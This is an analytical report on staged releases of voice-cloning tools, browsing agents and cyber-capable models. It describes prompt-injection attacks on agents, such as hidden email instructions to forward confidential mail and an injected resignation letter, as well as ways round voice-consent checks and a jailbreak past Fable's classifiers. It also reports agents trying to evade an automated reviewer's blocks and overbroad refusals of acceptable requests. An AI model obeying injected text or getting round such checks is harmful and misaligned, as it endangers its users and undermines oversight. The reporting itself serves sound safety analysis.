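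These results are good but hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't publish the number of test cases, and by the rule of three, catching 300 out of 300 would still be compatible with missing 1%. The 96% also depends on how common deviations were in the test. If half the test conversations contained one, the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal conversations. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, about 42 of every 43 interruptions would be mistakes. OpenAI reported that conversations in languages other than English might end more often than necessary. A small release is well suited to measuring how often this happens, because people notice when a conversation stops.

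OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices. The model correctly refused such requests 98% of the time, up from 83% for an early version. During the first small release, OpenAI told the model not to sing at all, as a copyright precaution.

### Systems that stayed in the laboratory, and one that didn't

Microsoft and Meta built voice-cloning systems that they chose not to release. Chen and colleagues reported that Microsoft's VALL-E 2 reached "human parity", meaning that its speech scored at least as well as real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker in two standard speech datasets. They called it "purely a research project", with no plans for a product or public access. They wrote that a real-world version should include a way for speakers to approve the use of their voice and a model for detecting synthetic speech. Meta announced Voicebox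 in June 2023 but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse.

However, both companies published papers on their methods. Withholding a finished model keeps the public from using it right away, but a paper gives other skilled developers a head start on building their own, so the protection lasts only until someone succeeds.

By then, open access to ElevenLabs' voice-cloning tool had already led to abuse. The company announced its public test version on 23 January 2023, according to Harrison Dupré's *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. Within a week, users of the forum 4chan were posting clips in which voices like those of the actor Emma Watson and the podcaster Joe Rogan made racist and violent remarks. Vice linked the clips to ElevenLabs, which acknowledged on 30 January that it had seen an "increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases".

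The company asked Twitter users for ideas. Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* listed the options it was considering, which included requiring payment details or identity documents, asking users to read a prompted text in the voice they wanted to clone, and approving each clone by hand. Tech Newsday reported that by 1 February the company had stopped free users from making custom voices, promised a tool for detecting AI-generated audio and said it would ban abusive accounts. Charging a few dollars probably deters people who only want to shock a forum, but it did not prevent the Biden call a year later.

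### Did holding back reduce fraud?

OpenAI's restraint could reduce harm only if it denied voice cloning to people who would not have got it elsewhere. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, Fortune (2024) pointed out that several start-ups were already selling the same ability. As with video deepfakes, small obstacles may still put off people with little skill or patience. This argument is stronger for teenagers who might use a free, easy tool inside ChatGPT to humiliate a classmate than for fraudsters, who will pay for a $5 subscription if they expect to make thousands of dollars.

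By the same reasoning, patients lost less from OpenAI holding Voice Engine back than they would have if it had been the only such tool. A patient who has lost their speech can also buy a clone from another company.

The best official figures on fraud come from the FBI, which counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025, published in April 2026 (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). People filed 22,364 such complaints and reported losing $893 million, about 4% of all losses in the report. PPC Land reported that scams in which a cloned voice imitated a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million, and some of these used fake videos and voices of celebrities, so the total for cloned voices is unknown.

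The $5 million figure is almost certainly too low, because the FBI counts a case as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, and many victims never realise that the voice was fake. Even 20 times that amount would be under 0.5% of the losses people reported to the FBI that year. This suggests that family-emergency calls with cloned voices were a small part of online fraud in 2025. It doesn't show that OpenAI's decision kept them rare, because there are no comparable figures for earlier years and the published totals don't show which company's tool the criminals used.

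I think one company's restraint probably prevented some casual abuse but little organised fraud, and I would read the evidence the same way without the FBI figures.

### Checking that the speaker agreed

Consent checks would protect more people if every voice cloning company used them. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies lacked basic protection against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew (2025) reported in March that Consumer Reports investigators had tried to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings. NBC Miami described how the companies' checks differed.

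| Service | Check before cloning | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, 2025 | A ticked box or similar statement | Lie |
| Resemble AI, 2025 | Audio recorded on the spot | Play an old recording from a computer, as the investigators did |
| Descript, 2025 | A spoken statement of consent | Have a clone from another service read it |
| OpenAI's Custom Voices, 2026 | Approval as a customer, then a set sentence in a matching voice | Possibly the same trick, for a customer OpenAI has approved |

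A voice cloned through a company with weak checks can be used to record the consent statement that a stricter company requires. OpenAI publishes its consent sentence, which is the same for every English speaker, so an attacker could prepare a recording in advance. A check that shows a random sentence and gives the speaker a few seconds to start reading would be harder to fake, though a clone that can speak in real time might still pass.

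Some newer products still rely on the user's word. *Alania-2* (November 2026), the developers' paper on a Turkish speech system, says that higher-quality clones require a live reading and a match with the speaker's voice. For instant clones, it acknowledges, "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse."

Sellers' checks don't apply to voice cloning models that people download and run themselves, such as CosyVoice 2, which Tang and Groh used for a follow-up test. Whoever receives the call has to guard against those. A bank can require a second proof of identity that doesn't depend on the voice, and a parent can hang up and call the child's usual number.

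## Previewing agents that browse the web and operate computers

Video and voice generators mostly endanger people who don't use them, but an agent that browses the web or operates a computer usually puts its own user most at risk, because it works inside that person's accounts. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may send an email or spend money before anyone notices the mistake.

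OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), on the company's first browsing agent, divides the dangers into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and websites that try to mislead it. Chatbot developers had years of practice handling harmful requests, but mistakes and hostile websites became much more serious once a model could act on what it read.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads them may obey. This can work because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the material the agent is reading as one stream of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to distrust instructions from outsiders. The training makes the model less likely to obey them but can't rule it out.

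Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a supplier's enquiry but contains an instruction in white text, invisible to the user, to forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The agent forwards them while the user waits for the drafts. Browsing makes such attacks easier because any page, advertisement or embedded document can contain instructions, and more damaging because the agent can click, download and fill in forms.

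Agents are harder to defend against attacks in outside content than against hostile users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on the GPT-5.6 models succeeded more often through tools and external content than through direct messages. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quoted experts who called the risks "a feature not a bug". An agent is useful because it acts on what it reads, so a developer can't remove the weakness by making it ignore web pages.

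### Mistakes without an attacker

Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI tested the agent on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication and a wrong item in a food order. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of errors like these five could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

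OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask for confirmation before steps that change something, such as sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Because the two figures are so close, OpenAI seems to have assumed that users catch the error whenever Operator asks. If users caught only 80% of the errors Operator asked about, about a quarter of all errors would still go through.

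### Limiting the agent as well as its users

OpenAI released its Operator agent on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers to its Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025), which cost $200 a month (Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Outside red teamers had to avoid causing real harm, so they sometimes attacked Operator with mock websites and emails. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks, and gave this as a reason to start with a small group.

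OpenAI also restricted what the agent could do. Operator refused banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a job applicant. It handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. On email sites it ran in "watch mode", pausing if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI deliberately made it overcautious. In one test it refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

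The table compares the main previews since Anthropic's 2024 beta of computer use, which lets Claude models operate a screen. Fortune (2026) credits that beta with pioneering the field.

| Agent and first release | First users | Blocked sites | When it asked the user | How access widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's computer use, October 2024 | Developers | Left to each developer | Left to each developer | Open to developers from the start, as a beta |
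| Google's Project Mariner, December 2024 | Testers chosen by Google | None listed; it worked only in the open tab | Before purchases and similar steps | May 2025, to US subscribers paying $249.99 a month |
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | US subscribers to the $200 plan | Sites that could enable harmful or illegal activity | Before orders, emails and other significant actions | July 2025, to cheaper plans, as ChatGPT agent |
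| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, with Europe delayed | None listed; it refused bank transfers | Before purchases and other consequential actions | 8 August 2025, to Enterprise and Edu plans |
| Perplexity's Comet browser, July 2025 | Subscribers to the $200 plan and invited users | None listed at launch | Not specified at launch | October 2025, free to everyone |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers from a waitlist | Financial services, adult content and pirated content | Before publishing, buying or sharing personal data | September to December 2025, in four steps, to all paid plans |
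| ChatGPT Atlas browser, October 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers for the agent; anyone for the browser | None listed; it paused on financial sites unless the user was watching | Before purchases and emails | July 2026, when OpenAI began moving its features into ChatGPT |

Companies merged several of these products into others. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced Operator's replacement, and its *ChatGPT agent* (2025) records when the replacement later expanded. Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reported that many of its features were moving to Google's Gemini products. In July 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described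 Atlas's closure, due on 9 August, as a reshuffle rather than a retreat from browsing.

Safety limits can disappear when a developer merges a preview into another product. At launch, the Atlas agent could not download files, run code in the browser or install extensions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads as a feature of the replacement. Downloads are useful, but they also give an attacker a way to put a file on the user's computer. Developers should therefore explain which limits they are dropping and why.

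### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic published more figures about its browser agent than most developers have about theirs, so outsiders can compare its test results with its decisions. Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude read pages, click and type in the user's browser. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose computers weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Its staff had already used early versions to manage calendars, draft emails and file expenses.

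Before the pilot, Anthropic tested Claude against 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios in an experimental "autonomous mode", in which the agent asked for approval less often. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted the user's emails after reading a fake message from the user's employer that requested a mailbox clean-up and claimed no further confirmation was necessary.

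Anthropic then gave the model clearer instructions about sensitive data, blocked the riskiest categories of site and began adding classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. These measures cut the attack success rate to 11.2%, below the rate for its older computer use feature. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, all of which Anthropic already knew about, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. These included instructions in hidden form fields and tab titles.

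Anthropic made wider access conditional on considering a broader range of attacks and getting their success rates "much closer to zero". It gave no target figure, so outsiders couldn't tell when it had met the second condition. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), the extension went from 1,000 users on 26 August to 10,000 on 16 September, and to everyone still on the Max plan's waitlist on 29 September. Anthropic may have had better internal results by September, but it published no new success rates until November, so the tenfold increase came with no public evidence that the risk had fallen.

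On 24 November, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and published results from a different test. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and adapted them over 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model, its success rate was 1.4% with improved safeguards and 7.6% with the original ones. Users could also choose the cheaper Haiku 4.5, which had become the default in October. Its rate was 2.4%. Anthropic called even a 1% rate a "meaningful risk". It extended access to all paid plans on 18 December.

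*Claude in Chrome is generally available* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that no attack in the original browser test still succeeded against the company's latest models. Anthropic therefore replaced the test with stronger attacks written by professional red teamers.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version without new safeguards | 23.6% |
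| Same | Pilot version with them | 11.2% |
| November 2025: adaptive automated attacker | Opus 4.5, original safeguards | 7.6% |
| Same | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| 2026: attacks by professional red teamers | Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Same | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| Same | Opus 5, latest safeguards | 0% |
| Same | Fable 5, latest safeguards | 0.3% |

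Opus 4.5 looked nearly safe in the November test but failed about twelve times as often in the 2026 test, which was harder and differed in other ways too. The 11.2% and 0.3% rates therefore don't measure progress on a single scale. The fairest comparison is within the 2026 test, where the rate fell from 16.7% to almost nothing. That is a large improvement, but red teamers may again find attacks that the current test lacks.

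### What an 11% success rate means for one user

The 11.2% figure is the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent meets it, not the chance of harm on an ordinary page. The risk grows with each attack the agent meets. If attacks are independent and each has an 11.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is just over one half after six attacks and 70% after ten. With a success rate of 1.4%, the chance after ten attacks is 13%, and with a rate of 0.3% it is 3%.

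The yearly risk depends on how often users encounter hostile pages, which nobody knows well. If one page in 10,000 carried an attack and an agent read 100 pages a day, it would encounter between three and four attacks a year. If each attack had an 11.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding in a year would be about one in three.

Anthropic measured the attack success rate in autonomous mode, and users who approved each action would have stopped some of these attacks. But attackers copy tricks that work, and such a trick may succeed close to 100% of the time. Few criminals would bother to write attacks for a product with 1,000 users, so a pilot without incidents would have been weak evidence of safety.

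Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the 11.2% attack success rate "still a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". The later results weaken that prediction for known attacks. His objection to the 2025 product was sound, because a bank or email provider wouldn't accept software that let one attack in nine succeed. Anthropic largely agreed that the product wasn't ready for general release, which is why it began with so few people and blocked financial sites.

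### What outsiders found after launch

During Operator's preview, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how a hostile page could steal a user's private information. Willison (2025) explained that Operator went to a site where the user was already logged in, copied a private email address and typed it into a text box on the attacker's page. OpenAI had instructed Operator to ask for confirmation before the "final step" of a task with outside effects, but the page could collect the address as Operator typed it, before anything was submitted. Operator also stayed logged in to sites between sessions unless the user cleared its cookies.

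OpenAI replaced Operator's model in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, including every financial transaction in the test. Its susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%, but this is a difference of about one scenario in a 31-scenario prompt injection test and could easily be chance.

More of the protection came from a separate monitor, which checked Operator's screen and paused the task when it detected a likely attack. After red teamers found new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day, much faster than retraining a model. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. At that rate, a task with 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of an unnecessary pause. A small preview can measure well how often such pauses happen.

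OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025 after thousands of hours of red teaming its agent. Fortune (2025) reported that within two days users were posting demonstrations of attacks to social media. In one, a button on a web page secretly copied content to the user's clipboard when the agent clicked it. The agent's log would show only the click. Asking for confirmation during the task doesn't help, because the harm can come later, when the user pastes a malicious link.

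Another weakness led Atlas to treat an outsider's text as the user's own request, according to *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), a record in the OECD's database of AI incidents. This could have led to a user's files being deleted.

OpenAI's security chief pointed to systems for blocking attack campaigns quickly, watch mode, and a logged-out mode in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's automated attacker later found a class of attack that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. In the company's demonstration, an attacker's email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. In December, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a new version of the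 agent trained against such attacks.

OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classed the problem, which also affected Comet, as a hazard because nobody had reported specific harm. That is mildly reassuring, though victims may not know that an agent has leaked data.

Inviting security researchers into a preview and paying them for each flaw they find would uncover more flaws before release. OpenAI announced a "bug bounty" of this kind for ChatGPT agent, but it began at launch.

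### Safeguards and error rates in late 2026

Claude's browser agent now approves most of its own actions. By default, a classifier blocks actions that don't match the user's request, and software probes scan incoming pages for attacks. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the agent now asks before opening financial sites, which the pilot blocked. Adult and piracy sites remain off limits, and Anthropic still prohibits the agent from trading shares, bypassing CAPTCHAs or collecting images of faces. It also strongly advises users not to manage their finances with the agent.

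OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for unintended actions in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The tasks contained traps such as ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran them with and without its confirmation policy, instructions on when the model should stop and ask.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
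|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved the older model's errors but made little difference to Astra's overall rate, and none of the improvement came from fewer data leaks. Confirmations work best when a model recognizes that an action is risky, so they help less when it is wrong about who may see a file and therefore doesn't request confirmation.

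OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, an announcement for business customers, claims 89% fewer unintended outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of the hardest scenarios. The table shows a fall of about 82% without the policy and just over 60% with it. The last figure is the most relevant to customers because the policy is on by default. With the policy on, Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. The rate in real use should be lower because ordinary work contains fewer traps, but one wrong payment can matter more than many minor errors.

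When software replaces a person in approving an agent's actions, the agent must also accept the software's refusals. OpenAI tested this by starting tasks just after an automated reviewer had blocked an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as a denied request for access, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. These were mostly low-stakes situations and OpenAI had turned off its other safeguards, but the result is a good reason to enforce important limits outside the model.

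### Widening permissions in stages

Developers can widen an agent's permissions in four stages, separately from the number of users:

1. **Read.** The agent looks at pages or files and reports what it finds. ChatGPT agent could summarise a connected inbox at launch, but the user had to log in through its browser before it could act there.
2. **Draft.** The agent writes an email or fills a shopping basket, and the user sends it or pays.
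3. **Act with confirmation.** The agent completes the task but stops for approval at risky steps, as Operator did before sending emails.
4. **Act alone.** The agent works within limits set in advance, while software checks its actions and people review some of them afterwards.

An agent that only reads can still leak private data if it can visit websites, because an attacker may get it to put the data into a web address and open the link. OpenAI asks users to approve certain links partly to keep the agent away from untrusted sites. A cautious first version would therefore read public pages without logging in, or read private files without access to the open web.

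Claude for Chrome began mainly at the third stage. In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to every Max subscriber and, on the same day, introduced "Follow a plan", which let users approve a whole task at once. The agent then needed no further permission within that plan. Testing the feature on a few existing users first would have let Anthropic measure the effects of the two changes separately.

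An agent's actions can be at different stages of a rollout. OpenAI sorted Operator's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse them. By that standard, a developer could let an agent label emails on its own long before letting it send them, and require confirmation for payments for longer still. Administrators at businesses using Astra can similarly limit it to approved websites and applications and expand the list over time. Enterprise access to the model was off by default at launch.

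Before removing a confirmation prompt, a developer can look at how often preview users rejected the proposed action. If 3,000 independent requests produced no rejections, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rejection rate. But users who approve everything without reading would produce the same record. The developer can check for this by including deliberately wrong proposals in a test account and counting how many of them users reject.

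Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything the agent does, including purchases and messages, even though by default its classifier now approves most actions. This policy was easier to defend when users confirmed each risky step. A developer confident enough to remove that confirmation could also promise to refund wrong purchases up to a stated amount, which would give it a direct financial reason to keep the error rate low.

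## Releasing restricted and public versions of one model: cyber-capable models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of 2026 deciding how to release models that could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Both settled on releasing two versions of one model. The public version runs behind safety classifiers, which block risky requests or pass them to a weaker model. Vetted defenders, such as operating system makers, get the same model with some of those classifiers switched off.

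A model without hacking ability would be simpler to release, but Anthropic attributes its models' hacking ability to general strength in coding and reasoning, which is what most customers pay for. Defenders need the ability too, because they often have to check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw before deciding how urgently to fix it. The developer therefore leaves the ability in the model and controls who can use it. The public version can then become generally available while access to the less restricted version stays limited indefinitely.

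### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, through which about 50 organisations used the model to secure critical software. The model had already found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

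Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once its safeguards could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It published this condition without a numerical threshold. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards first on a less dangerous model, and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned from the project.

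It reported after 45 days. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. Its published figures for this scan fall steeply from one stage to the next.

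| Stage of the open-source scan, by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| High or critical, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Nine in ten of the checked findings were genuine, which supports the claim that the model finds real flaws. But it overestimated severity, as nearly four in ten were either false alarms or less serious than it had judged. The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at their request.

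Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic said it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it becomes public. But it also described a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using a weaker public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that defenders' head start depended less on the model's strength than on whether people had time to act on its reports. Anthropic gave no figures for how many users had installed the patches.

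On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the newcomers included power, water and healthcare organisations, which were largely missing from the first group, and each newcomer had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm on that scale can justify a narrow first group. In response to what the preview had shown, Anthropic also said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

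### Fable 5, the public version

Anthropic wrote in its May report and again in the 2 June announcement that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public, and that as far as it knew, no other company did either. Seven days later it released such a model to the public as Claude Fable 5, and gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

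Part of the explanation is that Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch. It also settled for less than it had wanted on 2 June, when it was looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable's were strong but blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that its priority had been to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". This was reasonable because imprecise safeguards mainly inconvenience users, while weak ones endanger other people. But outsiders can learn little about when a restricted phase will end from a condition that can change this much in a week.

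When Fable's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. The same happens if the classifiers flag possible distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable's answers. A weaker answer is usually more useful than a refusal, and an attacker gets only help that was already available from Opus 4.8.

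In early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, but the rate varied widely between users. Someone planning a holiday would hardly ever trigger the classifiers, while a biologist might do so constantly, because most requests about biology and chemistry led to a fallback. OpenAI left Fable out of its comparison on one biology test because the model refused most of the questions. OpenAI is a competitor, but this result is to be expected from Anthropic's own description of the safeguards.

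Before the launch, outside testers who were offered rewards for breaking the classifiers spent more than 1,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. This result deserves more weight than the outside testers' failure to find one, because an attacker needs only one success and the institute would probably have got further with more time.

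Anthropic expected someone to succeed eventually, so it also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Attackers can spread an attack over many requests that look harmless separately, and investigators can't connect them if the records are gone. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looked at it. Business customers who had paid for a service that kept no data lost that option, though Anthropic has since made exceptions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a system, not yet available, that would monitor records stored by the customer. In the meantime, eligible security customers who already had a no-retention arrangement can keep it.

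### The order that took both models offline

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality reliably, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

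The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and rival models. It reported that many of them could find the same flaws and that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

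Anthropic's defence also depended on how it sets its classifiers, which block dangerous requests and also a band of probably harmless ones that it calls a safety margin. A narrow jailbreak will often get through only to this outer band. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique reached only that band, so the classifiers had failed without exposing the abilities they were meant to guard. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

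The government still had some reason to worry. Anthropic had told the public that its safeguards were the strongest it had ever applied, and a partner got past them within days. Officials could not know at once how far the bypass went, and Anthropic's comparison with other models came after the order. But a temporary halt while experts checked the report would have addressed that concern without singling out foreigners, since Americans can misuse a jailbreak just as easily.

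Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number at around 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

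According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department cited in its letter Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of either model, and to work with officials on releasing current and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

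Anthropic also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find the technique.

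If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A scale agreed before June might therefore have prevented the shutdown, provided someone other than the developer did the scoring.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to restrict the release. Accounts differ on how much power the government had over the choice of partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean no more than sending a list. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported a request to limit the release to vetted partners. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* reported that OpenAI could not release the model until the Commerce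 Department and the White House approved it. The difference may have been small in practice, because OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best models offline and had strong reasons to agree to a request.

OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their work reliably. It asked partners to report unnecessary blocks and delays. Thirteen days later, on 9 July, it opened GPT-5.6 to the public. In its post that day, OpenAI reported that partners and expert organisations had attacked the defences and helped to strengthen them. It did not publish how often the safeguards had blocked legitimate work, although vetted partners could have measured that well.

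According to the post, Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless requests they also blocked. The safeguards may have become better at recognising attacks or just stricter. OpenAI's description suggests some of each, since having a larger model review flagged conversations should improve accuracy, but the company also called its approach more conservative.

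OpenAI's results also show how quickly a restricted model can lose its lead. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Sol scored 73.5% with reduced safeguards, almost the same as the 74.2% scored by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than three months earlier. However, Sol failed to produce a full working attack on the Chromium and Firefox browsers without help. On 2 June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, but the first large rival, OpenAI, was close within four weeks.

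### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, the White House issued an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on vetting powerful models before release. It also set up a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle information about software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI worked with officials on what the order would mean in practice.

The order did not include a finished procedure. OpenAI said on 26 June that it was still working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic committed to giving government testers early access to any model that advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, with technical staff to help them. It also hoped for a shared industry standard, which it described as voluntary. In September, OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory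 requirements. The order therefore seems to have produced cooperation with the largest companies, but no binding system of approval. The government's strongest power over releases has come from export controls, which it used on Anthropic ten days after the order and can use again.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI could tie its restriction of Astra to its own rules. In August, OpenAI delayed the model because tests suggested it might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction.

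Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the test's flaws during training. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, OpenAI also found that the model could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web file. These findings are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the model could not have learned unknown flaws from its training data.

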